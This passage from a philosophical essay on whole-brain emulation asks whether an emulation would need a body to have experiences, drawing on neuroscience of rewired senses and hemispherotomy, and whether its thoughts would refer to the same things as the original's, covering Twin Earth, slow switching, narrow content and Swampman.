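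Kiverstein and Farina report in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* that Noë allows that a brain without a body might have some experience, but doubts that it could have the rich, stable and detailed experience of a world that people normally have. Many dreams are fragmentary, which fits his view, but some are as vivid as waking life, so detailed experience doesn't seem to require contact with the world at the time.

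### Rewired and substituted senses

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, the philosopher Susan Hurley and Noë looked for evidence in brains that receive unusual input. They distinguish two outcomes when signals from a new source reach an area of cortex. The area *dominates* if it keeps producing its usual kind of experience, and it *defers* if the experience comes to match the new source.

Some amputees feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand or arm as well. The usual explanation is that signals from the face have spread into the neighbouring area of cortex that used to receive signals from the arm. If so, that area dominates, meaning that it still produces feelings of the arm even when its input comes from the face.

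People who have been blind since early childhood provide the best example of deference. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, these readers made mistakes and felt extra dots or missed some. The same pulses had no effect on touch in sighted people. The visual cortex of the blind readers therefore seems to contribute to touch.

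In newborn ferrets, surgeons redirected nerves from the eye to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound. It developed maps like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets later responded to lights shown to the rewired side as lights rather than sounds. According to a researcher's account from Georgia State University, the ferrets could perceive light with their auditory cortex. But Block told Hurley and Noë that the area might have changed its function without changing what its activity felt like, and ferrets can't report whether the feeling changed.

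Hurley and Noë attribute the difference to how a brain area takes part in action. When a blind person reads Braille, her finger movements change the signals that reach her visual cortex, so the area becomes part of a loop through the finger and the page. An amputee can't change the signals from his phantom hand by moving it, so the area keeps its old role. Ramachandran's mirror box seems to support this explanation. It reflects a patient's remaining hand where he feels the phantom. When he tries to move both hands, he seems to see the missing one move, and he may then feel it move too.

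Sensory substitution devices create such loops artificially. One device turns a camera image into a pattern of pulses on the tongue. Ptito and Kupers trained people to use it to judge the orientation of a letter T. After training, the task activated visual cortex in people blind from early life, but not in sighted people. Kiverstein and Farina conclude that the device has become part of the machinery of the user's conscious mind.

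None of this shows that experience can change while brain activity stays the same. Noë later claimed the ferret studies did show it, but the blog post *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) objects that the surgery changed the internal structure of the auditory cortex. Hurley and Noë themselves say deference is compatible with brain activity fixing experience, since the same area can be active in different ways. Andy Clark, a philosopher who thinks notebooks and phones can be part of a person's *unconscious* mind, argues that such cases at best help to classify what experiences are of, and don't show which physical parts produce them.

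The evidence on rewiring is also disputed. *Against cortical reorganisation* presents the more conservative view that genes largely determine how the cortex is organised and learning only fine-tunes it. O'Regan (2013), in *Rewired animals and sensory substitution*, argues that changes in the cortex do not explain these cases. But even if Hurley and Noë are right about how a Braille reader's visual cortex came to serve touch, an emulation of her brain would copy the result.

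### Would a good enough vat be a body?

Philosophers often support the view that experience depends only on the brain by imagining a brain in a vat. A computer stimulates the brain's nerves just as a body would, and the brain supposedly has the same experiences as an ordinary person. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what the vat would have to do.

1. The vat would have to supply blood, or something like it, to each part of the brain according to what that part was doing.
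2. What each part needs depends on activity that the brain itself generates, so the brain would have to help regulate the supply.
3. To perceive normally, the brain would also need sensory signals that changed correctly with every movement it tried to make.
4. The best way to provide these, and probably the only way, is to give the brain sense organs and moving parts that it can control.
5. A system that sustains itself and controls its own dealings with the outside world is a body.

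So a vat that worked well enough would be a substitute body.

The biology behind the early steps is sound. Blood flow rises where neurons are active, and brain scanners rely on this. The brain also depends on pumps, filters and glands that respond to its needs. To produce perception, the equipment would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in time with the brain's commands to move the eyes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already pointed out that no computer could calculate or store the right signals for everything the brain might do next.

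Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that scientists can't explain consciousness by considering the brain apart from the body, and therefore that the body belongs to the smallest system that can be conscious. But even if experience causally depends on the brain having a body, or something that does a body's job, that doesn't make the body part of the experience. Thompson and Cosmelli also accept Hurley's point that brain activity could determine experience even if nobody could ever separate the brain from the body to check.

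An emulation can be separated from its body and the world in a way that a living brain can't. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that a brain in a vat would soon diverge from its embodied twin even if both received the same inputs, because brains are noisy and tiny differences grow. But a digital program that starts from the same state, with the same inputs and the same stored random numbers, will run exactly the same way each time.

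Suppose engineers connect an emulation to a robot on Monday and log every signal the robot sends while the emulation looks round a kitchen. On Tuesday, they reset the emulation to its state at the start of Monday's session and feed it the log, with no robot attached. Each emulated neuron still calculates its response to the others and does exactly what it did on Monday. If bodies matter only because of the signals they send, the emulation has the same experience on both days. A defender of the constitutive claim has to say that the emulation saw the kitchen on Monday but had a different experience, or none, on Tuesday, even though it described the kitchen in the same words on both days.

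If the emulation had turned its head the other way on Monday, it would have seen something else, whereas on Tuesday the log would have continued regardless. But on Tuesday the emulation never does turn its head the other way. A defender of the constitutive claim would have to explain why an unused possibility outside the emulation should affect what it experiences.

### Causes and constituents

Block mainly objects that Noë mistakes causes of experience for constituents of it. When someone looks at a tomato, bodily skill helps cause their brain activity. But according to Block, that activity would be enough for the experience however it arose, even in a brain formed by chance from drifting particles. He thinks the experience would feel the same, though it might not represent the same things.

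Thompson and Cosmelli reply that a stomach without a body isn't digesting anything, even if it goes through the same internal changes as a normal stomach. They think a brain without a body likewise isn't experiencing anything, because experience is an activity of a whole organism in its surroundings. The comparison works well for perception but less well for experience. Nobody can perceive a tomato that isn't there, but a person can dream of one, and the dream is like something for her. To extend the comparison to experience in general, Thompson and Cosmelli need their theory that experience is part of how an organism regulates its life, and Block disputes that theory.

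Thompson and Cosmelli have a better reply to the claim that neuroscience has already located experience in the brain. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that researchers have never found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with what someone experiences. People can also keep feeling pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such findings concern differences between experiences, such as seeing a face or a house, in people who are already awake, and don't explain why those people are conscious. Being conscious at all seems to depend on deep parts of the brain, such as the brain stem, which constantly exchange signals with the heart, the glands and the immune system.

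Block distinguishes the brain activity that makes an experience one of red rather than green from the wider background activity that a person needs to be conscious at all. Thompson and Cosmelli are right that the first kind may not be enough without the second. But the brain stem is part of the brain, so a whole-brain emulation would include it. Thompson and Cosmelli would still have to show that the glands and the heart do more than influence the brain.

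Clark offers a different reason for thinking that the machinery of experience is inside the head. Experience may depend on groups of neurons firing together with millisecond precision. The body is too slow to take part, and it acts as a low-pass filter, letting slow changes through and blocking fast ones. If so, the processes that produce experience are in the brain, and the body only drives them. According to Hanna's *Minding the Body*, Clark doesn't rely on brains in vats and finds his allies' appeals to them inadequate.

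Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye much faster than the brain can build up a coordinated response. They add that being awake is a slow background state, which fast activity may not explain. Both points weaken Clark's argument, which was conditional to begin with. A process can also have both fast and slow parts. But Thompson and Cosmelli have not shown that the slow parts extend beyond the brain.

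Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, agrees with critics that uploading is incompatible with the embodied view of the mind, but thinks they usually give the wrong reason. He says the main conflict is over what makes a mind the particular mind it is. Uploading assumes that the same mind could move from one physical system to another as a pattern of information, whereas on the embodied view a mind's identity depends on the details of its physical parts. He says this conflict has nothing to do with functionalism and is only secondarily connected to whether a machine could be conscious. If he is right, an embodied theorist could deny that the original person had moved into the computer without denying that the emulation was conscious.

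### When contact with the body is lost

No experiment has removed a person's whole body, but injuries and operations can remove much of the brain's contact with it.

Locked-in patients are awake but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brain stem. Many can still move their eyes and use eye movements to spell out messages. Their condition shows that experience doesn't depend on being able to walk, reach or speak. But they can see and hear, and O'Regan and Noë consider eye movement the most important action for vision. Their bodies also send signals to their brains.

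After a complete injury high in the spinal cord, a person can't feel or move anything below the neck, yet remains conscious. So experience doesn't constantly need sensations from most of the body. But the person still has the senses and movements of the head. The vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, still connects the brain with organs such as the heart, and the blood still carries hormones to the brain.

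Surgeons isolate brain tissue much more thoroughly in a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. They cut the connections between a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, but leave the isolated cortex in the skull with its blood supply. It can no longer receive signals from the senses, except sometimes smell, and it can't move anything. The patient goes on talking and acting with the other hemisphere. If the isolated cortex had experiences, it couldn't report them, and it would be what researchers call an island of awareness.

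Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied electrical recordings from ten awake children before surgery and about six months to three years after it. The surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Afterward, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves of fewer than two cycles a second.

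The team summarised each recording by how its power *P* changes with frequency *f*:

log *P*(*f*) ≈ *a* + *b* log *f*

The slope *b*, called the spectral exponent, is more negative when more of the power lies in slow waves. It reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in other patients, and it correctly classes people who are locked in, or dreaming under ketamine, as conscious. Colombo and colleagues compared the children with 44 others whose brain activity had been recorded awake and asleep. The connected hemispheres had values typical of wakefulness. After surgery, the isolated cortex had values between those of the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep.

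This makes it likely that the isolated cortex has little or no experience, but it isn't conclusive. In one large survey, people woken from the deepest non-REM sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time and some experience the rest of the time. People with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. Activity in the diseased cortex was also somewhat slow before surgery, and scalp electrodes can miss small areas of more wakeful activity.

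The evidence from brain scans is less clear. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found a pattern in the isolated hemispheres of two children that resembled the pattern in minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied a network of regions that is especially active when people daydream or remember. They found it in the isolated hemispheres of all eight patients they could test for it. Activity in its regions still rose and fell together, but the usual opposition between the network and some other areas was weaker. Bauer and colleagues think that consciousness requires this network but that the network's activity doesn't prove consciousness. Colombo and colleagues note that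 such networks can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

The slow waves give little evidence about whether a whole brain could be conscious without a body, because the isolated cortex has lost the rest of the brain as well. The other hemisphere lost its connections to the isolated one and didn't slow down, so Colombo and colleagues think the slowing comes mainly from the loss of input from deeper structures such as the thalamus and brain stem. That is a reason for caution about emulating only the cortex. If the isolated cortex did turn out to be conscious, Thompson and Cosmelli could point out that a living body was still supplying its blood.

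Brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, have never had a body. If one of them were conscious, the developmental claim would be false. Colombo and colleagues point out that an isolated hemisphere developed as part of a brain in contact with a body and the world, so some arguments against consciousness in organoids don't apply to it. Bauer and colleagues list organoids, and brains kept alive outside the skull, as other possible islands of awareness. But organoids can't report anything. They also lack the organisation of an adult brain, and if they aren't conscious, that may be the reason rather than their lack of a body. They depend on the laboratory for the nutrients that a body would provide.

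### No input, a simulated body or a robot

These views make different predictions about three emulations: one that receives no input, one that has a simulated body in a simulated world, and one that controls a robot. The table covers only the case where a computer can do the brain's part in producing experience, since otherwise a body wouldn't help.

| What experience needs | No input | Simulated body | Robot body |
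|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right brain activity | Experience if the activity stays wakeful or dreamlike | Normal experience | Normal experience |
| Input that changes lawfully with movement | At most something thin and unstable | Normal experience, if simulated objects count as things to explore | Normal experience |
| A self-sustaining body acting in the world | None | None, unless a simulated organism counts as one | None, unless the robot also sustains itself |

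An emulation with no input would be a poor test of these predictions. In a living person, nerves from the body are always sending signals to the brain, even at rest. If engineers left out these signals, the emulated brain stem might stop keeping the cortex awake. The emulation would then have no experience even on the view that only brain activity matters, because it wouldn't have the right activity.

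A simulated body raises the question of whether simulated things really affect one another. Thompson and Cosmelli say that a brain in a vat would need real senses rather than virtual ones, partly because the right signals would be hard to calculate in time. Engineers can pause an emulation while they calculate the next signals, but that doesn't meet Thompson and Cosmelli's requirement that a body sustain itself and deal with the outside world. Kanai and Ma, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, include the boundary between agent, body and world in the organisation that a machine must really have. If emulated neurons really affect one another, it is hard to see why a simulated hand couldn't really affect a simulated cup in the same sense. This leaves open what the emulation's thoughts about the cup would refer to.

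A robot body avoids this doubt, but the emulation would have to run fast enough to control it. If the emulation ran as slowly as the Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons, the robot would fall long before the emulation could respond to a trip. The emulation would also need other people to interact with. *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (Thompson, 2005) lists such interaction as a third way in which mental life involves the body, alongside self-regulation and the link between sensing and moving.

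In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum calls all this a small obstacle on the grounds that embodiment limits only the surroundings in which the hardware has to operate, not the kind of hardware. This is plausible if experience needs a body for its signals, or for something to explore. The simulated fly from Eon Systems suggests that the work wouldn't be trivial, since it needed hand-set connections and separate controllers for its legs. But engineers know how to approach the problem of connecting a brain to a body, and better maps of the nerves will help.

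Mandelbaum's reason fails if experience requires a body that sustains itself. The hardware would then matter, because a computer attached to a robot doesn't keep itself in existence as an organism does, however well the robot moves. Engineers would have to build something close to a living thing. But Thompson and Cosmelli's argument about the vat shows that a living brain depends on a system that responds to its need for blood and oxygen. An emulated brain needs neither from outside the computer, so the argument doesn't establish that experience requires a self-sustaining body.

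## Would an emulation's thoughts be about the same things?

An emulation could have all the experiences of the original person and still think about different things. Many thoughts are about things outside the head, such as a lake or a disease, and two thinkers with the same inner state may live among different things. Externalists about content hold that what someone thinks about depends partly on her surroundings or her past, while internalists hold that it depends only on her inner state. If externalists are right, the brain doesn't fully determine what a person thinks about, so copying it more exactly wouldn't guarantee that the emulation thinks about the same things.

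### Twin Earth and the patient with arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it isn't H₂O. It is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and Twin Oscar is his exact duplicate, with the same feelings and the same inner monologue. (Human bodies are mostly H₂O, which spoils the duplication, but Putnam could have chosen a substance that bodies don't contain.)

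The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When Oscar says "water", he refers to H₂O. When Twin Oscar says it, he refers to XYZ.
2. Words with the same meaning refer to the same things.
3. So the twins mean different things by "water".
4. The twins are alike inside.
5. So what is inside a speaker does not by itself determine what the speaker means.

Putnam defends premise 1 by describing how people use words like "water". Someone who points to a glass and calls the liquid water means any liquid of the same kind, and it may take chemists to discover which liquids those are. An internalist could object that in 1750 the word covered both liquids. In *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, Farkas describes this kind of answer, that both thinkers share one broad concept, as the natural way to resist a related argument. But this answer implies that chemists changed the meaning of "water" by analysing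 the liquid, whereas they seem to have discovered what people had been drinking all along.

Ordinary life has similar cases. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other English speakers know the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) mentions that British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" with opposite meanings. A Briton and an American who can't tell the plants apart could be alike inside in every relevant way and still refer to different plants by "chicory".

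Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, and he described the two Oscars as in the same psychological state. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the thoughts themselves can differ. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, but he also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man living through the same physical events, with the same pains, images and inner speech, in a society where doctors also use "arthritis" for some ailments outside the joints. That man's beliefs are about a broader group of ailments, not arthritis, and what he says about his thigh may well be true. *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head is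 therefore misleading. On Burge's view, thoughts are in the head, but which thoughts they are depends partly on what is outside it.

### What the two stories leave open

The two thinkers in each story are physical duplicates who have the same experiences by stipulation, so neither story can show whether experience depends on surroundings or only on the brain. To draw a conclusion about experience, an externalist must also assume that what an experience is like depends on its wide content, the content that varies with surroundings or history. Tracking theorists accept an assumption of this kind. Unless water and XYZ share whatever property the sense of taste detects, these theorists may have to say that XYZ tastes different to Twin Oscar than water does to Oscar, even though their brains respond identically.

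The stories assume that Oscar's dealings with water are enough to give him thoughts about it. They don't show that such contact is necessary, and *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* argues that externalists about content should reject the claim that it is. Burge suggested that someone alone in a waterless world might arrive at the concept of water by working out the theory of the H₂O molecule.

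Externalist arguments don't show that every thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, points out that these arguments rely on particular kinds of words, such as names, "this" and "here", and terms for natural kinds like water. He asks readers to imagine that they came into existence a moment ago as duplicates of someone else. They would be wrong about having parents and colleagues, but it seems coherent that they would still be thinking something. Ludwig calls the thoughts that would survive the loss of history and surroundings "Cartesian thoughts", and considers them psychologically fundamental because people use them to decide what to do. However, he thinks it is an empirical question whether a physical duplicate would have them, so internalism alone doesn't guarantee that an emulation would.

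### Brains in vats

Putnam later applied externalism to a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, with experiences just like ours. He relied on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint: a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The brain has never had any connection with trees, so its word "tree" doesn't refer to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam suggested three things it might refer to instead:

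- trees "in the image", meaning the brain's own succession of experiences;
- the electrical impulses that cause those experiences;
- the features of the computer program that cause the impulses.

On any of these suggestions, the brain is usually right when it thinks "Here is a tree". Its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats either, so it can't think that it is a brain in a vat. Putnam concluded that we can't be such brains, since we can think about real vats.

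Putnam's conclusion depends on the brain having been in the vat all its life. *Semantic Pragmatism and A Priori Knowledge* points out that someone whose brain an evil scientist removed last week could have had plenty of contact with vats before then. In *Brains in a Vat and Memory*, Kraft (2020) reports an emerging consensus that Putnam's argument fails against such recent cases, although Kraft thinks that simply switching to them is a poor response to Putnam. An emulation of an adult is more like the recent case than the lifelong one, because its memories come from a brain that had decades of contact with trees and water.

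### One emulation in three settings

Suppose engineers scan Ana, who has drunk water and swum in it all her life, and start her emulation in a robot on Earth, in a simulated world, or with no input at all. This table shows what the emulation's word "water" would most plausibly refer to in each case if externalism is true.

| Setting | On the first day | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on Earth | H₂O | H₂O |
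| Simulated world | H₂O | Simulated water when it asks for a drink, but perhaps still H₂O when it remembers Ana's swims |
| No input | H₂O | H₂O, if it still remembers what water is |

On the first day, it makes no difference whether the emulation is in a robot or a simulation. H₂O caused Ana's memories of water, and the scanner copied the brain states that stored them, so a causal chain runs from Ana's lakes to the emulation. People often refer to things this way. Someone who has never met Aristotle can talk about him because other people passed on the name. Some externalists would reply that a copy must acquire content through its own history. If they are right, the emulation's "water" refers to nothing at least until the robot has handled some water or the simulation has run for a while.

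If the chain is enough, the emulation in the simulated world begins with false beliefs. When it looks at a simulated glass of water and thinks "That's water", it is thinking about H₂O, and there is none in the glass. The robot's emulation avoids this problem because it sees real water.

All three emulations may also be wrong about themselves. Ludwig argues that, on any theory of content, a duplicate can't share the original's first-person thoughts, because "I" refers to whoever is thinking it. So when an emulation thinks "I swam in that lake", the thought is false unless the emulation is the same person as Ana, even if "that lake" refers to the right lake.

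### How a word slowly changes its reference

Externalists can work out what happens over ten years from a story they usually tell about Oscar. Someone moves him to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he never finds out. At first, his "water" still refers to H₂O. But as he drinks XYZ and talks about it with his new neighbours, most externalists think the word gradually comes to refer to XYZ. They call this slow switching. Oscar can't detect the change by reflecting on his thoughts, since everything seems the same to him.

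Externalists disagree about what happens to Oscar's concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes several possibilities. A concept of XYZ might replace his concept of water, or he might keep the old concept and gain a new one. The new concept might cover both liquids. It might even be indeterminate which concept he is using.

Jane Heal asks when a switch like this would be complete. In his first few days, Oscar's examples of "water" would be a mixture, perhaps including the ice he skated on last winter, which was H₂O, and the liquid from the tap in front of him, which is XYZ. Heal suggests that the reference has changed once remembered samples from the new environment set the standard for what counts as "water". This criterion doesn't specify a number of years, but after ten years in a simulated world, the emulation would have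 filled thousands of simulated glasses, and their contents could well have become its standard.

Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting people in relation to their present environment unless there is a reason not to. He thinks there is such a reason if the speaker intends to report a particular event from before the switch and would reject the new interpretation on learning about the switch. So when Ana's emulation asks for a glass of water after ten years, it probably means the simulated liquid, but when it remembers the cold water on the day Ana learned to swim, it probably still means H₂O.

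Digital memory makes this choice important. Suppose engineers find that the file storing the memory of that first swim has not changed by a single bit in ten years. If a new concept has replaced the old one, the memory used to be about H₂O and is now about simulated water. The philosopher Paul Boghossian used a similar oddity against externalism. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, it seems he should still know what he was thinking before the move, but he may no longer have the concepts he was using. An externalist can avoid this result by saying that the emulation has kept its old concept and added a new one. But the emulation might then combine a belief about H₂O with one about simulated water without noticing that they are about different things.

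The emulation with no input never encounters anything that could replace its old samples, so nothing would change what its words refer to. Its word "water" wouldn't come to refer to imagined water even if its memories faded and it imagined water more often than it remembered any, just as people's dreams of water don't make their word "water" refer to dreams. One externalist view in Ludwig's classification holds that content depends on a thinker's dispositions and present surroundings, not on the past. On that view, "water" might refer to simulated water from an emulation's first day in the simulated world, and to nothing in the emulation with no input.

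Slow switching also assumes that the thinker doesn't know about the move, but someone who had paid to be emulated presumably would. She might then call the simulated liquid "water" the way people call a statue of a lion a lion, and still reserve the word, strictly speaking, for H₂O. She could also talk to people outside the simulation and rely on them to say what counts as water, as Burge's patient relied on his doctor. An isolated society of emulations would be much more likely to change the word's meaning.

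### Narrow content

One internalist reply accepts that reference can change and looks for a kind of content that stays the same. Narrow content is content that all inner duplicates share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Chalmers, treat it as a function that takes an environment as its input and gives wide content as its output. If *f* is the narrow content of Ana's concept of water, then:

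*f*(Earth) = H₂O

*f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ

*f*(long life in a simulated world) = simulated water

If this function depends on the brain's causal organisation, a faithful emulation has the same *f* as Ana. Narrow content would then explain why the emulation, like Ana, reaches for a glass when it is thirsty, whatever is in the glass.

The main objection is that *f* doesn't seem to be something anybody thinks. Ana's thought that water is wet is about water and is true, whereas a function from environments to contents is neither true nor false until someone supplies an environment. Defenders can answer that *f* specifies how the world would have to be for her thought to be true if she lived in it. But to apply *f* to an emulation, they must still decide whether its environment is the simulated lake, the data centre, or the Earth where Ana formed her memories, for example. The dispute about what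 the emulation's thoughts refer to would therefore remain.

### Aboutness that comes from experience

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think that the basic kind of aboutness comes from experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that an experience of a crooked picture presents the world as containing one, and that what the experience is like is enough to tell us that it is accurate if and only if a crooked picture is there. Brian Loar argued that if an isolated brain were a twin of his own, its thoughts would seem to it to be directed at things, just as his seemed to him. On this view, if the emulation keeps Ana's experience, it keeps this basic aboutness in all three settings, but if it has no experience, none of its states is about anything in the basic sense.

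Experience alone can't determine reference, because the two Oscars have the same experiences but refer to different liquids. Horgan and Tienson accept that surroundings help to determine which liquid someone refers to. So even if their view is right, the emulation's word "water" could come to refer to something else in the simulated world, though its experience would still present a clear liquid in a glass.

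Unconscious belief is a more serious difficulty. Almost none of what Ana believes is conscious at any given moment. Uriah Kriegel and other defenders say that unconscious states get their aboutness indirectly, from their relation to conscious ones. Her belief that the keys are in her coat might be about keys because it would produce a conscious thought about them if someone asked. But critics can ask why the belief needs that relation, since it already guides Ana to her coat and combines with her other beliefs. If causal roles like these are enough for aboutness, an emulation without experience could have it too.

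### Are beliefs about a simulated world true?

Chalmers gives another reply, about whether the emulation's beliefs would be true. He argues that people who had spent their whole lives in a simulation would have mostly true beliefs about their "trees" and "water", which would be digital things made of computational processes. They would be wrong only about what these things were ultimately made of, much as people were wrong about matter before they knew about atoms. Putnam's suggestion that a brain in a vat uses the word "tree" to refer to features of the computer program leads to a similar conclusion.

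Chalmers accepts, however, that someone who had recently moved into a simulation without knowing it would be mistaken about where they were, because they would still be thinking about the places and things they had known before. His argument therefore applies to Ana's emulation only after its words have come to refer to simulated things. Its beliefs would then be true because they were about its new world, so they would not be the beliefs that Ana had about hers.

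The main objection is that digital water may be too unlike water for the emulation's beliefs about it to be true. Chalmers relies on a structural view of physical things, on which being water largely means affecting other things in the right pattern. If simulated water flows through simulated pipes and quenches simulated thirst, it has much of that pattern. But someone might think that real liquids also take up space in a way that numbers in a computer's memory do not, which would make the emulation's belief that its lake is ten metres deep false.

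On that view, the simulated world would resemble what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Dry Earth. The inhabitants of Dry Earth think they are surrounded by water, but they see only holograms, so their word "water" refers to nothing. The comparison is inexact, because simulated water has lawful effects on a simulated body, whereas nobody can drink a hologram. But whether the emulation's new concept refers to anything still depends on whether simulated things really affect one another or only represent things that would affect one another.

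### Beliefs and desires without feeling

An emulation with no experience might have no thoughts. Mandelbaum, unlike defenders of phenomenal intentionality, bases this conclusion on desire. He doubts that an emulation without feelings could want anything, or that it could have beliefs without desires for them to work with. In *Everything and More*, he adds that thinking starts from beliefs and needs some desire to motivate it, so an emulation that felt nothing might not think at all.

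Mandelbaum directs this argument at people who hope to create a billion emulated researchers and don't mind whether the emulations are conscious. Such emulations would be useful only if motivated to work. Engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it wouldn't know how to give an unmotivated copy a goal. Mandelbaum says the engineers would have built "giant calculators" that they could neither control nor understand.

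He accepts that philosophers commonly allow for unconscious beliefs. Desires seem much the same. A woman in dreamless sleep still wants her daughter to pass an exam, though she feels nothing. So not every desire comes with a feeling for as long as it lasts.

Mandelbaum could say instead that wanting something requires a disposition to feel something, such as disappointment if the daughter fails. An emulation without experience would lack any such disposition, so the conclusion would still follow. But this revised claim needs its own argument. Mandelbaum says only that wanting *seems* to involve feeling and that *some* motivations appear to have a feeling attached, which is compatible with others having none. Unconscious states in ordinary people don't disprove the revised claim either, because these people are conscious at other times and so aren't examples of a creature that has beliefs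 or desires but never feels anything.

The inference from having no desires to having no beliefs is weaker. If a drug removed all of someone's desires for an hour, she would hardly stop believing that Paris is in France. The belief could still guide her if she came to want to go there. If the capacity to combine with a desire is enough to make a state a belief, an emulation could have beliefs without wanting anything.

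Mandelbaum suggests, more tentatively, that evidence against our beliefs hurts. That may be true of beliefs about our own character or politics. But Burge's patient is merely surprised to learn that he can't have arthritis in his thigh. He gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Even where contrary evidence hurts, the effect on the person's other beliefs could occur in an emulation whether or not it felt anything.

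A faithful emulation would also keep acting, whereas Mandelbaum expects an unmotivated one to sit idle. He may be right about a copy that included only the brain's wiring and not the neuromodulators that affect motivation. But if the emulation includes them and reproduces their effects, it will send its robot body to find a cable when its battery is low, and it will work on a problem that would have fascinated Ana. If wanting requires feeling and the emulation feels nothing, it does all this without wanting to. Its employers might never notice, but this would be a serious loss for someone hoping to live on as an emulation, because the emulation would carry on with her projects without caring how they turned out.

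## Does it matter how the emulation came to exist?

Ana's emulation can plausibly think about real water on its first day because a causal chain connects it to the lakes she swam in. A duplicate could have the same inner states without that chain. If the duplicate's states would be about nothing, then reproducing a brain's organisation isn't enough for intentionality, and a copy's origin matters as well as its accuracy.

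### Swampman

In his 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices any difference.

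Davidson concluded that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't remember Davidson's house. Swampman doesn't mean a house when he makes the sound "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds, or have any thoughts.

Ludwig disputes part of this conclusion. He accepts that nobody can remember a house they have never seen, however familiar it seems, but someone who can't remember a house may still be able to think about houses. Davidson connects remembering and thinking by appealing to how people learn words. Ludwig replies that if learning a word means explicitly recognising its meaning, people probably learn very little of their vocabulary. If it only means going through a causal process that leaves them able to use the word, the lightning that created Swampman was such a process.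 Davidson could insist that the process has to involve houses, but he still needs to support that claim.

In a footnote, Davidson adds that an accidentally or artificially created object could think. Swampman only needs time to build up a history of dealing with things in the world. So even if Davidson is right, a machine can have thoughts, though perhaps not as soon as someone switches it on.

### How selection and learning give a state its function

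Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, is at least as interested in Swampman's missing evolutionary past as in the missing personal past that interested Davidson. She defends teleosemantics, the view that what a mental state is about depends on its function.

The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that a gland can have this function even if it is damaged and can't secrete any, so a thing's function isn't simply what it does. The philosopher Larry Wright suggested that the function of *X* is *Z* if and only if:

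- *Z* is a result of *X*'s being there, and
- *X* is there because it does *Z*.

This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but conducting electricity isn't its function. Most defenders of teleosemantics therefore say that a thing's function is what natural selection or a similar process selected it or its predecessors for doing.

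Fred Dretske held that learning can give an inner state a function. Suppose a loud buzz near Ana's head produces a certain state in her brain. After a wasp stings her, that state begins to make her flinch. On Dretske's approach, conditioning has recruited the state and given it the function of indicating wasps. If a harmless hoverfly triggers it, the state misrepresents the hoverfly as a wasp.

*Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) explains that a theory based on correlation alone has trouble allowing for such errors. If a state represented whatever regularly caused it, Ana's state would represent wasps or hoverflies, so it would be correct even when a hoverfly caused it. Teleosemantics can single out wasps because the state came to control her behaviour through what happened when a wasp was there.

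The answer from history isn't always so clear. *What really lives in the swamp?*, forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, describes experiments in which frogs leapt at any small object that moved like an insect. The paper uses these experiments for another purpose, but they also illustrate a difficulty for teleosemantics. Every fly that fed a frog's ancestors was also a small moving object, so it is unclear whether the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies or small moving objects.

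### Could present dispositions take the place of history?

Alternatively, a state might be about whatever it would respond to and act on now. When Davidson's wife walks in, Swampman says her name and smiles at her. Perhaps that is enough for his thought to be about her.

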